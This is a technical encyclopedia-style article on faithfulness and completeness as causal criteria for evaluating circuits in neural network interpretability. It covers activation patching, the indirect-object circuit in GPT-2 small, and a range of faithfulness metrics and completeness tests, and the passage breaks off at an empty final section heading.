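# Faithfulness, Completeness and Minimality as Causal Criteria in Neural Network Interpretability

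## Networks as causal systems that can be intervened on

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are criteria for judging claims that a particular part of a neural network produces a particular behaviour of that network. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network computes its output by examining its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from an input). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the three criteria together in *Interpretability in the Wild* to check their account of one small behaviour in a small language model. The criteria partly overlap with older definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency measure how far an effect needed its cause and how far the cause was enough to produce it.

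Outside this literature, "faithfulness" often means how closely an explanation matches the actual reasoning behind a model's behaviour, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes. This is the sense people have in mind when they ask whether a chatbot's written reasoning reflects its computation. In causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from statistical data, the Faithfulness Condition is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018).

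### The forward pass as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Computing the logits from the input once is called a forward pass.

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and two kinds of component write to it. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each position it can look back to, and adds in a weighted mix of what it reads there. (A head "attends to" a position when the weight is large.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms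 the vector at each position separately. If h₀ is the starting vector, the residual stream after layer L is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where Attn_k is itself the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer k. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central to the whole enterprise, because it splits the computation into separate contributions. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for any one input acts roughly like multiplication by a constant.

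The contributions add up, but they are not independent. A head in layer 8 reads a residual stream that already contains whatever the heads in layers 1 to 7 wrote. The forward pass therefore forms a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output is part of another's input. A component here is any part of the computation that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of the components or edges that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour.

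Some claims concern a direction instead of a component. A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations, and the dot product v · h measures how far an activation h extends along it. The simplest example is at the end of the network, where the model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Normalisation aside, the logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the final residual stream with the vector for "Mary". The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" therefore depends on how far the residual stream extends along the direction given by the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Researchers have also found directions for more abstract properties, such as refusal. Changing activations along one such direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model represents refusal only there,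 or that the direction captures the whole representation.

### Structural causal models and do(X = x)

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with an equation for each one that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

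Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The flame is then 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with Flame = 1 and leave every other equation unchanged. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on a variable changes its effects and not its causes. In *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, Pearl (2011) traces a good deal of confusion in statistics to the equals sign in such equations, which he reads as an assignment, like := in a programming language. The equation for the flame describes what produces the flame, and rearranging it does not give a description of what produces the gas level.

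The notation do(X = x) stands for this kind of replacement. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y = y when someone sets X to x, which can differ from P(Y = y | X = x), the probability that Y = y when someone observes that X = x. For example, a person who sees a high flame on a stove can infer that the gas knob is on, but not if they made the flame themselves with kerosene and a match.

In Pearl's full definition, which *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* reproduces, a model has four parts: external variables U, internal variables V, the equations F, and a probability distribution P(U) over the external variables. For a neural network, U is the prompt, V is the activations and logits, F is the trained computation, and P(U) is the distribution the experimenter draws prompts from. Nothing random remains once the prompt is fixed, so Geiger and colleagues drop the probabilities and use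 a deterministic model, in which an intervention replaces the mechanisms of the chosen variables with constants. The variables can be as coarse or as fine as one likes, and a whole layer can serve as one variable, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

The difference between observing a variable and setting it also matters inside a network. Suppose an early head detects that a name occurs twice, and two later heads both copy its signal, but only one of the two affects the output. Across many prompts, the activations of both later heads will correlate equally well with the model's answer. Setting each head's activation in turn shows which one affects the output.

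Networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments. A doctor can't observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, and so has to rely on averages over groups. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt, intervening on a single activation in the second run, and measure everything that changes as a result. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies. They also point out that the low-level causal facts about a network are in a sense already known, since the weights and activation functions account for every output, but that people still lack a true description of the network at a level they can follow. The hard part is deciding which interventions, with which results, would establish such a description.

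### Ablation, noising and denoising

The simplest intervention is ablation, called "knockout" in some papers. It replaces a component's activation with a value meant to remove its contribution, then runs the rest of the forward pass. This replacement value may be zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, or something else, and the choice can change the result.

Activation patching borrows the replacement from a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations because it tests for something more specific. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". The forward pass on this sentence is the clean run. The corrupted run is the forward pass on an altered sentence that lacks the information of interest, for instance the same one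 with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which calls for "John". The experimenter stores the activations of both and then makes a third, patched run, in one of two ways:

- Noising puts a component's corrupted activation into the clean run, to see whether the behaviour breaks.
- Denoising puts its clean activation into the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour comes back.

Researchers usually measure a patch's effect with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen incorrect one. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If noising a head lowers the clean run's difference to +1, the patch has covered 3 of the 8 points between the two runs. Denoising the same head might raise the corrupted run's difference only to −3, a recovery of 1 point.

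That mismatch is normal. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with logic gates. If C is active only when both A and B are, noising either one breaks C, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C is active when either A or B is, denoising either one restores C, but noising only one has no effect, because the other still carries the signal. The results also depend on a component's position in the network. In a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the results of everything upstream.

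Researchers now typically describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms this way, and so, still, does the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training. This usage is looser than Pearl's definitions, because "sufficient" here means enough to restore the behaviour in a particular corrupted run, with all the mechanisms that the clean and corrupted runs share still working.

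Which machinery the two prompts share depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. The table adapts some of the alterations that Heimersheim and Nanda list to the sentence above, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| John, Mary, Mary | which name is the answer, its place being unchanged |
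| Mary, John, Alice | whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | everything that handles the names |

Logit difference ignores components that raise "Mary" and "John" equally, such as one that only signals that a name comes next, which is usually what one wants. It is also close to linear in what components add to the residual stream. Probability is not linear in this way, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that simply damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

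### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues chose in 2022 and researchers have used ever since. Each example introduces two names and repeats one as the giver of something, and the model should finish with the other name. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and is the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. They generated examples from 15 sentence templates and random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average difference of 3.56.

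Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. Three classes detect the repetition. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, and Induction Heads attend to that token to produce the same signal. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the name they attend to a less likely output, which may guard against confident mistakes. The last eight, the Backup Name Mover Heads, mostly take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are ablated.

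The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of noising that changes only what one component passes directly to a chosen later one. They first identified the Name Movers, then the heads that shape the Name Movers' attention, and continued towards the input. Separate tests then checked what each class does. When the researchers passed a name through the weights of the three Name Movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also reasoned that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

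Calling the 26 heads "the circuit" is a slight overstatement, because Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task.

### What a causal claim has to show

Suppose an experimenter ablates one Name Mover Head and the logit difference falls. This shows that the head made a difference in those runs. "This head causes the model to answer Mary" is a larger claim, and it could be wrong for several reasons. The replacement value might be one that later layers never receive in normal use, so that the fall reflects general damage. The result might hold only for the contrast between two particular kinds of prompt. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is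 the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person but misses any that determine that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Or the head might be one of several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues list this problem first among the limits of mechanistic analysis, because researchers can find a real causal path and still be unable to tell whether it is sufficient or only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

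A null result is no safer. With an either-or arrangement, ablating a component that is hard at work can leave the output unchanged.

To justify the claim that a component causes a behaviour, Wang and colleagues test the circuit as a whole. Its 26 heads should do the task about as well as the full model does, they should include everything the model uses for the task, and each head should contribute. The first criterion is the easiest to check, because running the 26 heads without the other 118 takes only one altered forward pass per prompt.

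## Faithfulness: does the circuit alone reproduce the behaviour?

In a circuit-only run, the experimenter gives the model an ordinary prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit. To test their 26 heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. The average preserves what the sentences share, including their grammar, but removes information about which names occur and whether one is repeated. The researchers also kept each of the 26 heads only at the token positions where they claim it matters, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. If the model still favours "Mary" over "John" about as strongly as usual, the circuit is faithful.

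For a prompt x, let f(C(x); x) be the logit difference in the circuit-only run. Its average over the prompts of the task is

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(C(x);\,x)\right],$$

and F(M) is the same average for the full model. The circuit C is faithful when |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads, F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13% of F(M). The circuit alone therefore has an average logit difference of about 3.10 and recovers 87% of the model's performance.

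Wang and colleagues then scored a deliberately naive circuit, which leaves out all eight Backup Name Mover Heads, both Negative Name Mover Heads and some of the heads that detect the repetition. Its gap is only 0.1, a better score than that of the more complete circuit, probably because the omissions offset each other. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer raises F(C), leaving out heads that support it lowers F(C), and the gap measures only the net effect. The full model has a gap of exactly 0 with itself, so faithfulness does not measure how small a circuit is. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) concludes more generally that many different circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, and that reaching it does not guarantee completeness.

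### Ratios, divergences and accuracy

Later papers use the same term but define it with different formulas. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) makes the smallest change, turning the gap into a percentage, (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%, so that higher is better. Barez and colleagues use the ratio F(C) / F(M) and call it a sufficiency score.

Both versions treat a logit difference of 0 as the point where nothing of the behaviour remains. That isn't always right, because a model with every component ablated may still lean towards one answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore use a formula they credit to Marks and colleagues:

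$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with all its components ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. If the empty circuit scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. But if the replacement values come from sentences with the two names swapped, the empty circuit gives the opposite answer and scores about −4. The same circuit score of 3 then gives a faithfulness of about 7/8, or 0.875.

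All these formulas compare two tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distributions p_M and p_C:

$$D_{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t)\,\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 10%, while the circuit gives them 6% and 1% and spreads the other 93% over unrelated words. "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit looks perfect by that measure. But the KL divergence is about 1.27, because the circuit will usually name neither person. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness with KL divergence at the last token of the prompt and reports the circuit's accuracy separately. KL is poor for comparing tasks because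 it has no upper limit, so *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses 1 minus a related divergence that always lies between 0 and 1.

Researchers can also measure the circuit's accuracy on the task. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues that accuracy is closest to the original idea that a circuit should be able to do the task, and finds that circuits from earlier patching methods score poorly on it. But accuracy compares the circuit's answers with the correct answers rather than with the model's, so a circuit can score perfectly and still be a bad description of a model that gets a third of the questions wrong.

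### The two MIB scores

Mueller and colleagues trace much of this variety to two goals that share one name. Some researchers want the components that help the model do a task, while others want every component that affects the result, including those that make it worse. The benchmark has a score for each, and both scores grade a method of finding circuits across many circuit sizes. If C_k is the circuit the method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the model's edges, then

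$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark approximates the curve by measuring f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

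Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 over half the range of sizes and 1.4 over the other half. Its CPR is 1.0, the same as for a method that matches the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.4. A method whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.4 would have a higher CPR than one that matches the model exactly, which makes sense only for the first goal.

The table gives CMD for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method that did best overall. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 on these tasks.

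| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, answer stated in the prompt | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| School science questions, easy | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard | – | – | – | 0.22 |

So the scores get worse as the task gets more realistic, and on the original task an 8-billion-parameter model is no harder than GPT-2 small. However, CMD barely penalises a method for failing on very small circuits. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the area, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it would still have a CMD of about 0.01. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition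 built on the benchmark later that year, in which methods did well if they combined several sets of edge scores or dropped components whose contribution was unstable.

### Scores above 1

A faithfulness of 1.2 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the ablation removes components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 1.167 and 1.486 for two automatically discovered circuits for indirect object identification, using averages as replacement values. The methods that found them, ACDC and Edge Pruning, are both designed to match the model's whole output distribution, not to strengthen its preference for the right answer.

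Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a more extreme case. They studied sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as those beginning "After the politician signed the bill". A comma should come next if the politician signed the bill, and "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. The behaviour they measured was the difference in probability between the two continuations. Their components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

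In Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, a circuit of 65 features for these sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48. Another circuit, with 155 features, for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", had a faithfulness of 0.20. The second circuit is closer to the full model's score of 1, differing by 0.80 rather than 2.48. Hanna and Mueller take both deviations to mean that important features are missing, and don't claim to have described the full mechanism. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and more than 1,000 in the larger Gemma-2-2b, too many to interpret by hand.

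Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 simply because the denominator is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists 817 faithfulness scores for circuits with 5% of a model's edges, most of them tested on a different version of the task from the one used to find them. Of these scores, 125 fall outside the range, the lowest being −0.85 and the highest 2.49.

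The problem is worst for single prompts, where no averaging smooths it out. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing. The score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the incorrect ones, and the baseline is the score on the corrupted prompt. On one question the model scores −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The circuit's ratio is therefore 2.15 (about 0.26/0.12), even though it prefers the right answer and the model doesn't. On another question the model scores lower on the real prompt (0.17) than on the corrupted one (0.39), and a circuit that scores lower still, at 0.09, gets a ratio of 1.32.

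Their alternative, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), measures the distance from the model in either direction and stops at 0:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Here L is the performance measure, q the prompt and q′ its corrupted version. The circuits that scored 2.15 and 1.32 now score 0 and 0.68. Barez and colleagues point to this metric as a remedy in their 2026 survey. It loses some information because every circuit that misses by more than the gap in L between the two prompts scores 0. When that gap is tiny, even a circuit that misses by very little can score 0.

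### Matching averages and disagreeing prompts

Wang and colleagues take the difference between F(M) and F(C), which are both averages over prompts. This can hide mismatches between the model and the circuit on individual prompts, as the table shows with invented logit differences for four prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 5 |
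| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

By the 2022 definition this circuit is perfect, with a gap of 0. Yet its output differs from the model's on every prompt, and on the fourth it gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one. Averaging the absolute differences on each prompt, as in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which builds statistical tests on such scores, gives a mediocre gap of 3. A third option is to calculate the ratio of circuit to model on each prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write the score this way in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) does the same with an empty baseline and averages the results. With a baseline of 0, the four ratios are 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and −5, which average to an absurd score of about −0.79.

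The fourth prompt has a close counterpart in the real circuit. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 by the ratio formula and agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right. But it reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. On the rest it gives the correct name, whereas a faithful circuit would repeat the model's mistake. Since errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, they barely affect the average.

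The researchers then looked for missing components and restored 63 more combinations of head and position. This raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on fresh prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts the model gets right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Comparable random additions reached 41% at best, so the circuit's larger size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object that changes hands. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have read from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

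*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculated the KL divergence between circuit and model for a million pairs of a prompt and a corrupted prompt. For indirect object identification, the divergence averaged 5.15 but ranged from 0.03 to 14.64, and the worst cases often had a kiss or a necklace as the object. The test was harsher than the usual one because the corrupted prompt could also differ in its place and object. A circuit for another task did much better on the same test. In that task, GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and even in the ten worst cases the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

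The gap between right and wrong answers also appears in larger models. On the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B preserved 80.0% of the model's correct choices and 54.9% of its errors. Part of this gap arises because models tend to make errors when two options are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the model's choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared only prompts on which the model's choice was equally close, the circuit preserved just 46.7% of the correct choices, a smaller share than it preserved of the errors. For indirect object identification, the gap remained after the same adjustment. They recommend reporting agreement separately for the prompts a model gets right and wrong, and regard this as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

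### Circuits for a single prompt

One response to the detail lost in averages is to look for the edges that matter for a single prompt, as Wu and Barez do, instead of one circuit for the whole task. This is harder than finding a circuit for many prompts, because the estimates of each edge's importance are noisy and can't be averaged across prompts. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a circuit for the whole indirect-object task recovers roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits found for individual prompts recover less than 50% on average.

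They solve this by writing nine paraphrases of the prompt, finding a circuit for each of the ten versions, and keeping the circuit that is most faithful on the original. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, circuits with 1.3% of the edges of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reach an average NDF of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, reaching that score takes 51.7% of the edges. On astronomy questions in Llama-3-8B, a circuit with 0.3% of the edges reaches an NDF of 0.4.

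Choosing the best of ten circuits by the score one then reports raises that score. Wu and Barez checked this by taking the best of ten random circuits, whose score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, ten times as many. So selection explains some of the result but not most of it. There is also some evidence that NDF tracks something useful. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, Wu and Barez switched off the gender-related features they found in the most and the least faithful of the ten circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the most faithful circuits and 0.23 for the least faithful.

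### What a score applies to

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the prompts, the metric and the method used to ablate the rest of the model. Changing the ablation method can sharply lower the score. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 67 heads preserved none of the model's preference for the right answer when the ablated values were replaced with averages over ordinary text.

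The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompts, as it does in activation patching. The MIB benchmark corrupts some multiple-choice questions by relabelling the options from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez point out that the resulting circuits mostly match labels to options. They instead keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", which reveals the edges that relate the question to its answers.

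A high faithfulness score also does not show that a circuit is specific to its task. *GKnow* (2026) studies how models with 7 and 8 billion parameters handle gender, and looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of performance. One circuit, found on prompts where the model predicts gender from a stereotype, did better at predicting gender from a pronoun than the circuit found on the pronoun prompts.

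The 80% cut-off is also a convention, and changing it can reverse which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs, again on indirect object identification. The ordinary model's circuits must become much larger to improve much beyond a faithfulness of 85 to 90%, while the other model's circuits keep improving steeply over the same range.

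## Completeness: does the circuit contain everything the model uses?

A faithful circuit can leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model M with two identical paths to the answer, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Each path stops working if it loses any of its parts, and the model can do the task as long as at least one path works. C₁ alone does the task as well as the whole model, so it counts as perfectly faithful. But the model also runs C₂ on every prompt, so a full explanation has to include both.

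Their solution is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and compare them again. Let K be any subset of the circuit C. C ∖ K is then the circuit without K, and M ∖ K is the full model with only K ablated. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

is small for every K ⊆ C, where F is the average logit difference, as before.

Suppose the imaginary model has a logit difference of 4 if either path works and 0 if neither does.

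| Circuit C | Ablated subset K | F(C ∖ K) | F(M ∖ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C₁ fails when K = C₁, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit while the model still has C₂. The circuit with both paths passes for every K, because the model has no third path.

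### The two extremes: K empty and K = C

If K is empty, the incompleteness score is just |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, the score becomes

$$|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|.$$

In this removal test, the gap is small only if ablating only the circuit does about as much harm as ablating the whole model.

A complete circuit has to pass at both extremes, so if the empty circuit can't do the task, completeness implies that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour and that the model can't produce it without the circuit. Chang and Bergen (2025) also write in *Bigram Subnetworks* that completeness implies both sufficiency and necessity.

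A circuit can pass both the faithfulness and removal tests and still be incomplete. Suppose a behaviour needs head X and at least one of heads Y and Z, and take the circuit {X, Y}. It is faithful because it produces the behaviour on its own. It also passes the removal test, because ablating it leaves the model with only Z, which can't produce the behaviour without X. But if we remove K = {Y} from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has only X and fails, while the model still has X and Z and succeeds. Only a K that is neither empty nor the whole circuit reveals that the circuit is incomplete.

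Chang and Bergen's own subnetworks may be a case of this kind. They looked for the parameters that let a language model make bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, they found a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters. Its losses on individual tokens correlate at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. Ablating such subnetworks drastically harms the full model's predictions. Yet Chang and Bergen don't claim that the subnetworks are complete, because other parameters might also be able to produce bigram predictions.

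### Searching for a subset that fails

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and testing each one requires two averages over many prompts. Wang and colleagues could not test them all, so they looked for bad subsets in three ways. They drew ten subsets uniformly at random. They also set K to each class of heads in turn, such as all the Name Mover Heads. They reasoned that the circuit should do badly without an entire class, while the model might have spare components that fill in. Finally, they used a greedy search to build subsets one head at a time.

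The random and class-by-class subsets all gave small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets of the circuit's heads with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. When some of these subsets are ablated from both the circuit and the model, the two give very different results.

The greedy search starts with K empty. At each step it samples ten of the remaining heads and adds one of them to K. As printed in the paper's appendix, the algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's score, which isn't necessarily the one that most widens the gap between circuit and model. A search that directly maximized the gap might find a larger one. The largest gap the researchers found was 3.09, but the true maximum could be higher.

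The paper lists four greedy subsets, each containing four to seven heads. About 1.4% of the 67 million subsets have seven heads or fewer, so ten random draws had roughly a one-in-seven chance of including at least one that small. This may partly explain why random sampling found nothing.

What the circuit is missing is less clear, because the greedy subsets mix heads from several classes and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. All four subsets contain at least one Induction Head and one Previous Token Head, so the omissions might concern how the model detects the repeated name. The researchers left that question to future work.

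The researchers ran the same tests on the naive circuit, which had the better faithfulness score. It did badly even on the random and class-by-class subsets, where the model scored much higher. For example, the model loses only 5% of its logit difference when they ablate all three Name Mover Heads, because the backup heads take over. The naive circuit has no backup heads, so it has little left to copy the name with. The 26-head circuit therefore does better on the easier completeness tests, but under the greedy search the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

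A negative result from this kind of test is hard to interpret because it depends on how thoroughly someone searched. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* does not test its circuits for completeness, partly for this reason, noting that the procedure takes a lot of compute and that it is unclear how to choose sensible ablations. Instead, it selects edges by the absolute size of their effect, so that the circuits also include components that work against the right answer.

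### Becoming complete by losing a part

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván argue that the formula doesn't match the plain-language idea of a circuit that contains everything the model uses. The test only removes components, whereas one would expect a completeness test to add them and see whether the circuit improves. The formula also includes faithfulness as a special case, so every unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete, and the score doesn't show how to fix the circuit.

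One of their examples is a model with three nodes whose outputs are added together. Node A does the task perfectly. The other two nodes output −1 and +1 on every prompt, so they cancel out. If we ablate only one of them by setting its output to 0, the sum is wrong and the model fails. Let F be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and take the circuit {A, +1}.

| Ablated subset K | What is left of the circuit | What is left of the model | Incompleteness score |
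|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, +1 (fails) | A, −1, +1 (succeeds) | 1 |
| +1 | A (succeeds) | A, −1 (fails) | 1 |
| A | +1 (fails) | −1, +1 (fails) | 0 |
| A, +1 | nothing (fails) | −1 (fails) | 0 |

The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, but removing +1 leaves {A}, which counts as complete because it succeeds and fails exactly when the model does. Niels and Iván find this counterintuitive, since "incomplete" normally means something is missing.

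{A, +1} is missing −1, though, which cancels +1 in the model. Adding −1 would fix the mismatch just as well as removing +1. The verdict that {A} is complete is harder to defend, because {A} leaves out two nodes that can each affect the answer. Chang and Bergen's stricter version of the criterion requires a complete circuit to include every relevant parameter, where a parameter is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour after some ablation anywhere in the model. Applied to nodes, this makes −1 and +1 both relevant, because each changes the answer once the other is ablated. The original formula only ablates parts of the circuit being tested. When that circuit is {A}, the test never ablates just one of −1 and +1, so their effects stay hidden.

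The example also depends on zero ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, and the average of a node that always outputs +1 is +1, so ablating it would change nothing. The problem can still arise under mean ablation if two components' outputs vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel.

The objection about adding components is only partly right. M ∖ K contains everything that the circuit omits, so an omission raises the score if it makes a net difference for some K. But the score doesn't show which component was omitted, and it doesn't reflect omissions that always offset each other.

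### Matching the model under intervention

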